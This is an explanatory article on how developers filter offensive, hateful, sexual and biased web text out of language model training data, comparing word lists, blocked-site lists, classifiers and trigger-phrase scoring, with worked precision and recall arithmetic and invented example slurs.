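# Filtering offensive or biased web text from language model training data

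## What is filtered out of web text, and how a filter is judged

Language models learn mostly during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by predicting the text in a very large corpus. For most open models, the bulk of that corpus comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive contains encyclopedias and court records, but also racial abuse, pornography and a good deal of ordinary prejudice. A model that learns to predict those pages can write similar text, so most developers filter the corpus first, removing some of what they do not want the model to imitate. Developers disagree about how to filter and, in some cases, whether to filter at all.

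Developers can filter text before pretraining or any later stage of training. After pretraining, they may move on to adaptation, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of text. Most finish with post-training, which includes stages such as instruction tuning and preference training that shape how the model behaves.

### From crawl to corpus

On a football forum page, one user might abuse another for his religion in the middle of a long argument about a penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the steps such a page would go through.

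The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 releases of Common Crawl. A program extracted the readable text from each page, then checked the page's address against a blocklist of spam and adult sites. The forum is not on the blocklist, so its page passes this check. Simple rules then removed documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and a small classifier removed those not in English. These steps cut the pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication removed exact copies (about two thirds of what remained), then near copies and long repeated passages, which left 9.7 billion. Finally, classifiers gave every document a quality score and one of 24 topic labels, including "Adult Content". The developers used both to decide how often each kind of page should appear in training, if at all.

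This last stage might well remove the forum page because its prose is poor. None of the steps, as the developers describe them, checks for the insult.

Many pipelines include a step that filters out toxic text. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual order as quality filtering, then deduplication, then toxicity filtering. The last step often uses a toxicity classifier, a model trained on human-labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be rude, hateful, threatening or obscene. Checking a web address takes almost no computation, whereas a classifier has to process the whole text, so running the classifier last, on the text that remains, saves computation.

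Fine-tuning data contains far less text than pretraining data, so developers can screen it with larger classifiers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on Openness in Artificial Intelligence and AI Safety, describes using the same kinds of classifier that guard live chatbots to clean fine-tuning data offline. A developer might use a 1-billion-parameter model to screen live chats and a 27-billion-parameter model to screen the training set, where speed matters less.

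### Kinds of unwanted text

Offensive text is the broad category, covering anything likely to insult, disgust or upset a reader. Wang and colleagues repeat the usual definition of toxic text, "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion", which fits comment threads better than web pages. Hateful text attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race or a religion. Sexually explicit text is defined by its subject and need not insult anyone. Biased text favours or disfavours a group, sometimes in courteous language and sometimes only through a pattern across many sentences.

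Some examples help. Suppose that "plonder" is a slur for people from Velmar, an invented country.

- Abuse: "Plonders like you should be driven out of this town."
- A court report: "The witness said that the defendant called her a plonder before he struck her."
- Reclaimed use, by a Velmaran: "Proud plonder, third generation. Street party on Saturday!"
- Polite contempt: "With respect, Velmarans are simply not suited to positions of trust."
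- A neutral sentence: "The Velmaran cleaner finished her shift at six."

A word list that contains "plonder" removes the first three sentences and keeps the other two. Most people who wanted to remove the prejudice would remove only the abuse and the polite contempt. The sentence about the cleaner is harmless by itself, but a model can learn to associate Velmarans with cleaning if a corpus shows them cleaning offices thousands of times and hardly ever performing surgery. "Velmaran" is an identity mention, the literature's term for a word or name that refers to a group or its members. The word is not offensive, but it appears very often in offensive text.

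In *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web*, Balayn, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared 219 computer science papers with the psychological literature and found that researchers often confuse these categories, using the wrong term for the language they study. They also stress that how people judge such language depends on who is speaking, to whom, and the reader's own experience. They cite evidence that classifiers attach negative labels more often to tweets in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, than to tweets in Standard American English.

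In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) address the court-report problem by adding a "topical" class alongside safe and toxic. It covers pages that discuss a harmful subject neutrally, such as news of a riot or clinical advice on self-harm. The distinction is sensible but hard to automate. Most of the pages that their trained classifier wrongly labelled toxic simply reported someone else's hatred or violence.

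A filter designed for one kind of text may remove little of another. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), blocklists of web addresses reduce pornography but leave most other toxic text in place. Of the four widely used filters that *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits, one is a list of mainly sexual words, two target hate, and only one is a general toxicity classifier.

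### Rules, people and error rates

A template rule is a fixed pattern that a person writes once and a machine applies to every document. The best known is the C4 word list, a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words" that some papers call the Shutterstock list. Google used it to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the April 2019 Common Crawl. Other template rules include blocked addresses, text patterns, and a fixed question that a language model answers about every page.

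In human-in-the-loop cleaning, people choose sources, set cut-off points, label examples or check samples, while machines process the rest. Most real pipelines also use template rules, which makes the two approaches hard to separate. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) sorts the practices in 55 model reports into eight strategies and cites the BLOOM model's training corpus as an example of human involvement. Language communities drew up a list of approved sites in workshops, which a crawler could then apply mechanically. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model released by the company Reflection, describes a tighter loop. A search ranked candidate rules by how much each would raise the average quality of the remaining text per token removed. The team inspected what the leading candidates would delete and keep, picked one, sometimes moved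 its cut-off or chose a lower-ranked rule instead, and then repeated the process. Reflection used this loop to improve general quality, not to target offensive text.

Judging a filter requires four terms. The first is the threshold: most classifiers give each text a score, and the filter removes any text that scores above the threshold. The other three terms are fractions, illustrated in a table of invented counts for 10,000 pages.

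| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive pages | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless pages | 240 | 9,560 | 9,800 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of removed texts that the filter should have removed, here 160 of 400, or 40%. Recall is the share of texts the filter should remove that it does remove, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter removes, here 240 of 9,800, or about 2.4%.

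A developer who published only the last figure would seem to have an excellent filter, yet six in ten of the pages it deletes are harmless. The reason is that harmless pages outnumber offensive ones 49 to 1. If p is the share of pages that are offensive, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

With the table's values of r and f, precision is 40% when 2% of pages are offensive and about 6% when 0.2% are.

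When offensive pages are rare, most of the pages a filter flags can be benign. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran a safety classifier over a large sample of Olmo 3's training text and audited 975 documents that the classifier had put in its most severe class. Only 2.7% belonged there and 61% were benign, including domain-registration records, safety data sheets and source code. Test scores can understate this problem. On the 491 pages that Mendu and colleagues had experts label, Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51. But they had chosen those pages to represent every category of harm, and the tool's precision should be lower on a raw crawl, where offensive pages are much scarcer.

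Lowering the threshold lets less toxic text through but discards more harmless text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes filtering at Perspective scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, well below the 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating comments. These low thresholds discard many documents whose classification is uncertain. Removing someone's comment on that basis would be unfair, but discarding one page among billions is easier to defend, at least if the losses do not fall mostly on the same people.

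### How much offensive text crawls contain

Estimates of how much web text is offensive depend heavily on the detector. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) sampled 5.8 million pages from a late-2020 web crawl. One classifier flagged 4.02% of them as hate speech, and another flagged 5.24%. A list of hateful terms flagged the 6.38% of pages with at least three hits, and would have flagged 17.78% if one hit had been enough. Sexual content was measured only with a word list, which found at least one term on 2.36% of pages and ten or more on 0.73%.

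Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, label a million Common Crawl pages against detailed guidelines. It put 4.1% in their toxic class, which also covers self-harm, illegal activity and misinformation. Sexual content accounts for 2.2%, close to the earlier count. Hate and violence account for only 0.2%, at least twenty times less than Luccioni and Viviano found. Adding the 1.2% of pages that merely discuss hate or violence does not close the gap. Nor do the pages the model missed, since in testing it caught about six in ten of the toxic pages in this category. The older classifiers were trained on social media and forum posts and probably raise many false alarms on long web pages. It seems safe to say that a few percent of raw pages are offensive in some sense and that sexual material is the largest part, while open hatred may well be under 1%.

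General quality filters do not reliably remove offensive text. One common method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A model trained on Wikipedia scores each page, and developers keep the pages with low perplexity. When Luccioni and Viviano divided their sample into thirds by perplexity, ten or more sexual terms appeared on 1.98% of pages in the worst-scoring third and 0.08% in the best. But hate speech can be fluent, and one of their classifiers found it at nearly the same rate in both groups, 5.66% in the worst third and 5.77% in the best.

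Mendu and colleagues counted 2.1% of C4's pages as toxic, even after its word list and other cleaning. Sexual content was down to 0.5%, but hate and violence were at 0.3%, no lower than in the raw crawl.

### What recent model reports disclose

Some developers specify how they filter. *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open multilingual model, trained toxicity classifiers in nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. This threshold is easy to understand, but it can remove mostly harmless pages. If only 1% of the pages in a language are toxic, at least four in five of the removed pages are harmless, however good the classifier. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a Portuguese project, set apart documents that scored above 3 for toxicity, roughly 2 billion tokens out of 320 billion, and published them as a separate subset for research. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents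 a small German model for phones, used only a public blocklist of web addresses and fixed rules and word lists against profanity.

The Beam report covers the filtering of offensive content in much less detail than other filtering. Reflection explains over several pages how it reduced 245 billion raw web pages to a training set. For two filters that catch faulty scans of PDF pages, it gives precision, recall and false positive rates, with the repetition filter's test sample reweighted to match the full corpus. On offensive content, Reflection says little more than that automated filtering removed "not safe for work" material and that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. It gives no threshold or error rate for that filter and no count of what the filter removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier had already noticed that model reports were becoming vaguer on this subject.

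### Four positions

Developers and researchers take roughly four approaches. One relies on fixed rules, mainly word lists and blocked sites, which take little compute and which outsiders can inspect line by line. Another uses a language model to filter text with written phrases. Because nobody can read a web corpus in full, *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) uses what a model has already learned to find unwanted text. The researchers write a trigger phrase, a sentence that typifies an unwanted view, and score each document by how likely the model finds that phrase as its continuation. In principle, this can catch politely worded contempt that a word list misses.

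Advocates of human review answer that only people who know the context can tell abuse from a court report or a reclaimed slur, and that their judgement should guide automated filters through labels and checks. The last camp would leave much of the offensive text in and correct the model afterwards. Its supporters can cite *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), which notes that few studies have measured how filters affect a model and suggests reducing toxic behaviour at later stages instead. They can also cite Wang and colleagues, who report that filtering makes a model less likely to write toxic text but worse at recognising it.

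## The case for word lists and blocked sites

A developer can filter pages with just a word list and a program that searches text for its entries. Nobody has to label examples or train a model, and searching is cheap. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of running all of C4's published cleaning scripts at thousands of dollars. Those scripts process a month of Common Crawl, including 1.1 billion English pages, and filtering by word list is only one of their steps.

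A fixed list also gives the same result for the same page, no matter who applies it or when. A commercial classifier's results may change because the vendor can change the model without notice, and *Toxicity of the Commons* criticises developers' reliance on such classifiers for this reason. Word lists are also easy to inspect. A person can read a few hundred entries in minutes and find exactly which one caused a page to be removed.

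C4 shows why this openness is useful. Google's lawyers would not let the team release the corpus itself, according to Orr (2023) in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, so the team published code that rebuilds it. Dodge and colleagues then hosted a rebuilt copy and a second version made with every rule except the word list. The list removed any page that appears in the second version but not in the first. Much of the criticism of the C4 word list rests on that comparison, which would have been far harder to make with a private classifier.

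### How the C4 word list works

The rule is simple. The program deletes any page that contains a word on the list, even if the word appears only once, in a footnote. It does not count matches, weigh some words more heavily than others or consider the surrounding text.

C4's filter removes a whole page if it contains a listed word, the placeholder phrase "lorem ipsum", or a curly bracket, which is a sign of computer code. For the word "Javascript", it removes only the line containing the word, because many pages carry a warning that the visitor should enable Javascript.

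*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced C4, justifies its word list by grouping offensive language with placeholder text and source code as material unlikely to help with the team's target tasks, such as translation, summarization and question answering. On that view, wrongly deleting a page is a small loss because the crawl contains plenty more.

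The list came from Shutterstock, a company that licenses stock photographs. Its engineers wanted to keep certain words out of the site's search suggestions and recommendations. In the notes to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), they say they chose entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They admit that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures, and invite anyone to add words.

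The English word list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. Blocking these words is sensible for search suggestions, because a user who wants to search for one can still type it in full. But filtering a web crawl with the same list also removes a clinic's advice on safe sex.

Google's engineers filtered C4 with a public list of some 400 words that had been made for another purpose. One of C4's creators explained why in a July 2022 interview with Orr. Nine engineers were developing T5, the model that C4 was meant to train, and none of them was in charge of the data. They were reluctant to decide for themselves what counted as good web content, and Google would not have let them publish their own exclusion list. The creator called using the public list "the best bad option" and described the resulting filter as "bone-headed".

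The team was short of time and staff, so the choice is understandable. But the team still relied on a judgement about offensive text, one that Shutterstock's engineers had made for search suggestions.

Public lists also change, which weakens the claim that they are reproducible. Orr reports that the *Washington Post* found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, although the word is on the list. Somebody may have added it after Google built the corpus. A developer who wants others to repeat the filtering has to record the list's version as well as its name. The Shutterstock list no longer has a maintainer, according to the notes to its successor, *LDNOOBW V2*. The successor merges many such lists into more than 50,000 words across 75 languages, which native speakers still need to review.

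### Why the list removes long pages

Dodge and colleagues measured the corpus with and without the word list. The list cut the number of documents by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but it cut the number of tokens (here, roughly words and punctuation marks) by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion.

The removed pages were much longer than the rest. They averaged 1,400 tokens (42 billion tokens across 30 million documents), while the pages that stayed averaged about 430.

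Some of this follows from the rule itself. Suppose that each word on a page has the same small chance p of being a listed word, independently of the others. A page of n words escapes only if every one of its words is unlisted, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the page contains at least one listed word is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the table, p is 1 in 10,000. The last column gives the chance of two or more matches, which matters for one of the repairs discussed below.

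| Words on the page | At least one match | At least two matches |
|---|---|---|
| 430 | 4% | 0.09% |
| 1,400 | 13% | 0.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 9% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 59% |

A word list is about three times as likely to remove a 1,400-word page as a 430-word page, even though the longer page's language is no worse. It is very likely to remove a 20,000-word court judgment.

Length alone could explain why removed pages average 1,400 tokens and kept pages 430. If each token has a small chance p of triggering removal, the chance of removing a page of n tokens is close to pn. The average length of the removed pages is then the average of n² divided by the average of n. Before filtering, pages averaged about 500 tokens. For removed pages to average 1,400, page lengths would need a standard deviation of about 670 tokens, which is plausible for the web, where a few pages run to tens of thousands of words.

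Real pages do not follow the formula exactly, because listed words cluster. A pornographic page may contain dozens, while most pages contain none. Genre may also contribute, since novels, forum threads and court judgments tend to be long and probably use listed words more often than product descriptions do.

The 8% figure understates the list's effect. The 21% figure is more relevant to a developer who wants long, coherent documents in a training set.

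### How blocked-site lists work

Because a blocked-site filter looks only at a page's address, the developer can apply it before extracting any text.

One much-used list comes from a university in Toulouse, where Fabrice Prigent compiled it for squidGuard, a program that blocks websites on a network. Prigent combined sites found by a search robot with outside databases, personal additions and suggestions from volunteers. In January 2020 the adult category held just under 2 million domains. The list comes with a warning that it may contain mistakes, and an address for reporting them.

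Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) started from this list when building RefinedWeb, an English web corpus for the Falcon models. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, they selected categories containing about 4.6 million entries and tested them on a sample of 832 million pages. These entries matched 6.04 million pages, or 0.73%.

The researchers then checked by hand every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages, the largest of which matched 79,000. Some were blogging platforms or pop culture news sites. The list wrongly blocked fewer than 100 domains, but these accounted for a significant part of what it would have removed, because each held thousands of pages.

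A mistake in a site list can do far more damage than a mistake about a single page, but it is also much easier to find. A developer can sort the entries by the number of pages they match, which puts the worst errors near the top, and one person can check the top of the list in a day or so. A classifier's errors, by contrast, are scattered across millions of documents.

No list includes every site, so Penedo and colleagues added a second rule that searches the address for suspicious words. They sorted these into three groups:

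- Strict words, such as "groupsex", block the address wherever they appear, even inside a longer string, because some sites run words together or break them up to escape filters.
- Hard words, such as "porn", block it only when they stand as whole words.
- Soft words, such as "sex" and "webcam", block it only if at least two of them appear.

The team kept "ass" out of the strict group because it would have blocked any address containing "massachusetts". A single "dick" in an address was not enough to block it either, which helped avoid blocking medical and legal pages.

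Penedo and colleagues, who made the best-known argument for blocking sites, call their approach "neutral filtering". They rejected word lists like C4's because these remove too much medical and legal text. They also decided against a toxicity classifier because it might remove too much text from minorities.

Calling the filter "neutral" is an overstatement, though. About 99% of the entries the team used from the Toulouse list are adult sites, and only 390 fall under hate, racism and the like. In practice this is a pornography filter with some protection against fraud and spam. Abuse on a respectable site, such as the football forum, stays in the corpus. The team also didn't avoid classifiers entirely. When they drew up the words for their address rule, they consulted pages that a toxicity classifier had scored highly, though people inspected the data and made the final choice.

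A later team used Perspective API to compare samples of 100,000 documents from RefinedWeb and two other corpora. Their summary measure is roughly the average score on a scale of 0 to 100. For sexually explicit content, RefinedWeb scored 2.4. RedPajama, for which the team recorded no site or word blocking, scored 2.2. The team's own corpus, which used site lists, a word list and two classifiers, scored 1.3. These corpora differ in many other respects, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a site list, but it gives no reason to think that a site list alone is enough.

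### A long list that deletes little

That third corpus was WanJuan-CC, an English dataset from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) blocked about 13 million domains and 36,289 words. Their word list is about ninety times as long as C4's, but they call it conservative because they tried to leave out words that would delete too many pages.

The damage a word list does depends on how often its entries appear in ordinary text, not on how many entries it has. The word "sex" appears in medical advice, census forms and biology lessons, so blocking it might do more damage than blocking ten thousand rare compounds that appear only on pornographic sites.

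A cautious list has lower recall. Jin and colleagues compensated with two classifiers, one for toxicity and one for pornography. Together, the two lists and two classifiers removed 14.3% of the documents that remained after deduplication. The team reports only this combined figure, so readers can't tell how much the words alone removed.

The site list also helped train the pornography classifier. The team took 100,000 pages from known pornographic domains and an equal number from elsewhere, refined the labels with an automated service, and set aside a hand-labelled portion for testing. A blocked-site list can therefore supply training labels with little effort, even for developers who would never rely on it as their only filter.

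Fixed rules may be most defensible as a first pass. They remove the blatant cases with almost no computation, and the developer can save slower methods for the pages that need them. Many errors that seem serious when a word list is the only filter matter much less if the list contains only words that almost never have an innocent use.

### Where matching fails

Any filter that searches for words will wrongly delete some text, most obviously text that quotes an offensive word. A word list that includes "plonder" deletes a court report in which a witness repeats the word, any dictionary entry explaining why it is offensive, and perhaps a charity's guide to reporting racist abuse.

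Word lists also remove some medical and legal text, because doctors have to name parts of the body and courts have to describe sexual offences. When Dodge and colleagues examined pages that the C4 list had removed, they found clusters about health, science and law.

Other words have both an offensive and an innocent sense. *Toxicity of the Commons* describes a collection of historical newspapers in which "bitch" was common and always referred to a female dog or other animal. Orr's essay on C4 gives examples of birds, plants and other creatures whose names would be enough to delete a page from a natural history site.

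Word lists also miss disguised spellings. A list that contains the made-up slur "plonder" misses "pl0nder" and "p l o n d e r". The developer can add these variants or search for fragments inside longer words, but fragments also match harmless words such as "Massachusetts". People are most likely to disguise a slur when they expect moderators to remove it, while court reporters and doctors have good reason to spell it correctly. A word list therefore tends to catch careful writers and miss some of the abuse it was meant to remove.

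The most serious failure of word lists is that they miss contempt expressed in ordinary words, like the polite remark that Velmarans are not suited to positions of trust. Dodge and colleagues point to innuendo and microaggressions, which are small slights against members of a group, and advise against using word lists on web corpora at all.

Better matching can reduce the earlier problems, with some trade-offs, but it can do little about this one. A developer whose main worry is that a model will learn prejudice should probably not expect any word list to prevent it.

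### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to shorten the list by removing "sex" and other common words with innocent uses. This would spare many harmless pages and lower p for every page in the crawl, but it would let through pornographic pages written in mild language. Someone would also have to decide which words to drop, the decision C4's makers had hoped to avoid.

Another fix is to remove a page only if it has at least two matches. If listed words fall at random, this lowers the chance of losing an ordinary 430-word page from 4% to less than 0.1%, as the last column of the table shows. But it worsens the bias against long pages in relative terms. A 1,400-word page is three times as likely to be removed as a 430-word page when one match is required, and about ten times as likely when two are required. The filter would also miss short abuse such as "Plonders like you should be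 driven out of this town", which contains only one listed word.

A density filter accounts for length more directly by dividing the number of matches by the number of words on the page. ROOTS, the corpus used to train the BLOOM model, excludes pages with a high ratio of words associated with pornographic spam. Such a rule keeps a long court judgment that quotes one obscenity but removes a page that repeats sexual terms in every line. It also lets through long, mostly harmless pages with a burst of abuse in the middle, such as the football forum.

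A developer could instead remove the offending sentence and keep the rest, much as C4's program removes a line about Javascript. On the assumption used above, only about 0.2% of 20-word sentences contain a listed word, so accidental matches would remove very little text. But sentences depend on one another. If the filter cuts the sentence in which the witness repeats the insult, the judge's next remark may refer to an insult that no longer appears. In a forum, the filter might delete the abuse and leave the angry replies to it.

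Unlike these repairs, a pattern with slots accounts for how words combine. The developer writes a template such as "offensive word, pronoun, group" instead of a single word, and fills each slot from its own list. "Damn those Velmarans" fits the template. "Damn this rain" and "those Velmarans live next door" do not, though the first contains a swear word and the second names the group.

In *Developing Linguistic Patterns to Mitigate Inherent Human Bias in Offensive Language Detection*, Tanyel, Alkurdi and Ayvaz (2023) built more than 3,000 search queries for Turkish tweets by combining a list of swear words with a list of frequently targeted groups. The queries had to account for Turkish grammar. For example, "Arap" (Arab) becomes "Arabı" when it is the object of a verb, so a query for "kill the Arab" has to use "Arabı".

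In a sample of 100 tweets found this way, two annotators agreed that only 2% were not offensive. This is impressive for a rule, but it probably overstates how well the rule works. The 2% excludes tweets on which the annotators disagreed, so precision may have been lower than 98%. The sample also came from social media, where people quote insults less often than in news reports or court judgments.

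The team used the patterns to collect training examples for a classifier, not to delete pages. In their English experiment, they tested what the extra slots contribute by adding tweets found by different kinds of query to a standard training set, then measuring the classifier's recall and F1 score. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and here it is averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets.

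| Tweets added to the training set | Recall on offensive tweets | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 80.6% |
| Found by an offensive word alone | 70.0% | 79.4% |
| Offensive word, pronoun and group, in fixed order | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| Offensive word, pronoun and group, in flexible order | 78.6% | 75.8% |

Offensive words alone did not improve recall. The full pattern raised it by up to eight points, but the F1 score fell by almost five because the classifier also raised more false alarms. Tanyel and colleagues accept this trade-off because they consider a missed insult worse than a false alarm. That view is reasonable for moderating a social network, but much harder to defend for a crawl in which harmless pages vastly outnumber offensive ones.

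Patterns also take more work than word lists. Each language needs its own templates, endings and lists of targets, and somebody has to think of every group that people might abuse. Even then, a hateful phrase next to a group's name may be there only for emphasis, as Tanyel and colleagues found in some of the Turkish tweets. Patterns still match a newspaper that quotes "damn those Velmarans" and miss the polite sentence about positions of trust. They also miss a Turkish tweet the researchers discuss, which said that everyone should stick to their own culture. Annotators had labelled it offensive, but the trained classifier missed it too.

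## The case for written phrases and questions scored by a language model

Word lists miss the polite remark about Velmarans and positions of trust, but most people could explain in a sentence what is wrong with it. If a language model can apply that explanation to billions of pages, people can write a short rule that still takes account of context.

A written rule also makes the developer's values explicit, so outsiders can read it and object to it. A developer who decides the rule is too strict can rewrite it in minutes, whereas changing a classifier trained on human labels may require relabeling thousands of examples.

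The rule can be a trigger phrase, which expresses the unwanted view, or a question about the page.

### How a trigger phrase scores a page

Helen Ngo and colleagues at the language model company Cohere proposed trigger phrases in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 366 gigabytes of web text from C4 and Cohere's own scrapes. They call this corpus unfiltered, although Google removed every page containing a blocklisted word when it built C4.

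They then wrote four phrases on political and racial themes. One was "Social justice warriors hate the white race", which they considered typical of modern white supremacist rhetoric. The filter works as follows:

1. The program takes the opening of a document, d, and appends a trigger phrase, t. It cuts the combined text to at most 384 tokens.
2. The model computes how likely each token of the phrase is, given the document and the tokens of the phrase before it.
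3. The program combines the logarithms of these probabilities into a score, log p(t|d).
4. It repeats this for every phrase and keeps the document's highest score.
5. If that score is above the threshold, it removes the document.

The team set the threshold at −4.0. The published scores make sense only as averages per token. An average of −4.0 means that a typical token of the phrase has a probability of about 2%, since e⁻⁴ is 0.018. If −4.0 were the total for the whole phrase, that exact phrase would have about a 2% chance of coming next, which is implausibly high.

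Suppose the phrase is "Velmarans cannot be trusted". It should score fairly high after the polite sentence about positions of trust, because it continues the argument, and lower after the invitation to a Velmaran street party, where it would be a surprise. The document doesn't need to share any words with the phrase for the phrase to score high.

A phrase made of common words will score higher after any document. This is harmless with a single phrase, because correcting for it by dividing p(t|d) by p(t), the phrase's probability with no document before it, would shift every log score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. But the Cohere team applied the same threshold, −4.0, to four phrases, so a phrase that starts out more probable will cross it more often, even if the developer cares more about the others. A separate threshold for each phrase would avoid this.

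Before using the phrases, the team applied a word list to remove explicit content and racial slurs. They had edited the list so it would not delete pages for words like "asian" or "canadian". The −4.0 threshold then removed 3.7% of the data.

### What eleven readers found

Eleven Cohere employees labelled a sample of documents from both sides of the proposed cut.

| Readers' label | Share of documents proposed for removal | Share of documents proposed to keep |
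|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Discusses or opposes harmful views | 5.86% | 0.80% |
| Harmless | 83.16% | 92.66% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.55% | 5.88% |

Harmful text was 14 times as common in the group proposed for removal, so the score is clearly somewhat informative. But only 9.43% of the text in that group was harmful.

Calculating recall requires the size of each group. The team describes the high-scoring documents as the top 10%. If that tenth is the group proposed for removal, then out of 10,000 documents, the 1,000 proposed for removal would include about 94 harmful ones, and the 9,000 kept would include about 59. Recall would be 94 out of 153, or about 61%.

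The −4.0 threshold removed less than a tenth of the data. If it removed the 370 highest-scoring documents out of 10,000, it caught at most the 94 harmful documents in the top tenth, for a precision of about 25% and a recall of 61%. If harmful documents were spread evenly through the top tenth, it caught about 35, for a precision of 9% and a recall of 23%. The real figures probably lie between these, so at least about three in four of the removed documents were not harmful.

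A developer might accept that, since the total loss is under 4% of the corpus. The C4 word list removed 21% of the tokens.

The wrongly removed documents suggest that the score measures how plausibly a phrase could come next after a document. With the phrase "Antifa is anti-American", the filter removed a news report about Donald Trump's complaints over German cars, an artist's page of links to comics and video games, and a newspaper's rules for reader comments. The rules asked readers to avoid hateful material, but a political insult could quite plausibly appear below them.

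This also explains why text that discusses or opposes harmful views was seven times as common among the proposed removals. An article refuting a racist claim usually has to repeat it, which makes the claim a likely continuation of the article.

The team also compared the method with Perspective API, which did not flag most of the text the phrases removed. Judging by the readers' labels, much of that text was probably harmless, though some may be contempt that a toxicity classifier does not detect.

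### Results for the trained models

To measure the effect of filtering, the team trained 355-million-parameter models on different versions of the corpus. They tested the models on LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, and on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which measures perplexity (lower is better). To measure toxicity, they had each model continue 5,000 prompts, scored the continuations with Perspective API and reported a maximum toxicity from 0 to 1.

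| Training data | LAMBADA accuracy | One Billion Word perplexity | Maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 67.99% | 41.26 | 0.93 |
| Word list only | 62.19% | 46.68 | 0.88 |
| Word list, then all four phrases | 67.54% | 43.49 | 0.78 |
| Word list only, then 30,000 more steps on phrase-filtered text | 61.89% | 47.65 | 0.80 |

Adding the phrases to the word list lowered toxicity and improved both benchmark results, though the unfiltered model still did best on the benchmarks. This is the best evidence for trigger phrases, but the quality gain is puzzling. Accuracy on LAMBADA recovered almost completely, even though the phrases only remove more pages from the word-list corpus and cannot restore any text the list deleted.

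The model that trained further on the phrase-filtered text did not improve on LAMBADA, which counts against the explanation that the removed pages were unusually bad training material. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of the gain, since the team reports only one result for each condition. Three of the four models trained on text filtered with a single phrase also beat the unfiltered model on LAMBADA, though none matched its perplexity.

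The fall in toxicity is more convincing. Filtering with any one phrase alone lowered the score to between 0.75 and 0.84, below the word-list figure. Further training on phrase-filtered text also lowered it, to 0.80, which is useful to a developer who cannot afford to repeat pretraining.

Ngo and colleagues wondered whether filtered models did worse because the benchmarks contain offensive text. They found listed words in 2.3% of the One Billion Word examples. They trained two 128-million-parameter models and tested them with and without such examples.

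| Training data | Test examples | LAMBADA accuracy | One Billion Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | All | 48.97% | 73.12 |
| Unfiltered | Without listed words | 48.89% | 85.69 |
| Word-list filtered | All | 46.15% | 80.44 |
| Word-list filtered | Without listed words | 46.17% | 94.31 |

Removing the offensive examples hardly changed the gap on LAMBADA, which fell from 2.8 points to 2.7. The team still suggests that offensive text in the benchmarks partly explains the lost performance, but this experiment provides little support for that. It is more likely that the word list lowered performance by deleting useful text.

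### Limits of trigger phrases

The method needs a fairly capable scoring model. Models with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find text related to the phrases. The scoring model must also be trained on unfiltered text, because it has to model how people who hold the unwanted views write.

Searches using phrases about sexism and homophobia turned up less harmful text than searches using political ones. The team suspects this is because its corpus contained too much news from 2011 to 2020. If so, the weakness is general, because a model will rate a view as a likely continuation only if its training data included enough pages that argue for it. Trigger phrases would then work worst for groups that the web rarely discusses, and for prejudices that arose after the scoring model was trained.

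The team also tried to generate phrases automatically, using a technique for finding text that provokes bad output from a model. The resulting phrases were near-gibberish and useless for filtering, so people still have to write them.

Because the program reads only the opening of each document, it would miss abuse in the middle of a long page, as on the football forum. A developer could score every passage instead, but that would take more computation and create more chances of a false alarm.

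Ngo and colleagues also raise the risk that a government could write phrases typical of its opponents and use the same method to remove dissent from a model's training data. Openly stated values are a safeguard against this only if the developer publishes the phrases.

### From phrases to questions

A developer can avoid some of these problems by asking about the page itself instead of what might follow it. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, placed a text in quotation marks, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and looked at the model's next word. They calculated the score from the probabilities of two possible answers:

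p(threat) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 6% and "No" a probability of 2%, the score is 0.75. The formula leaves out the other 92%, which is spread over words that don't answer the question.

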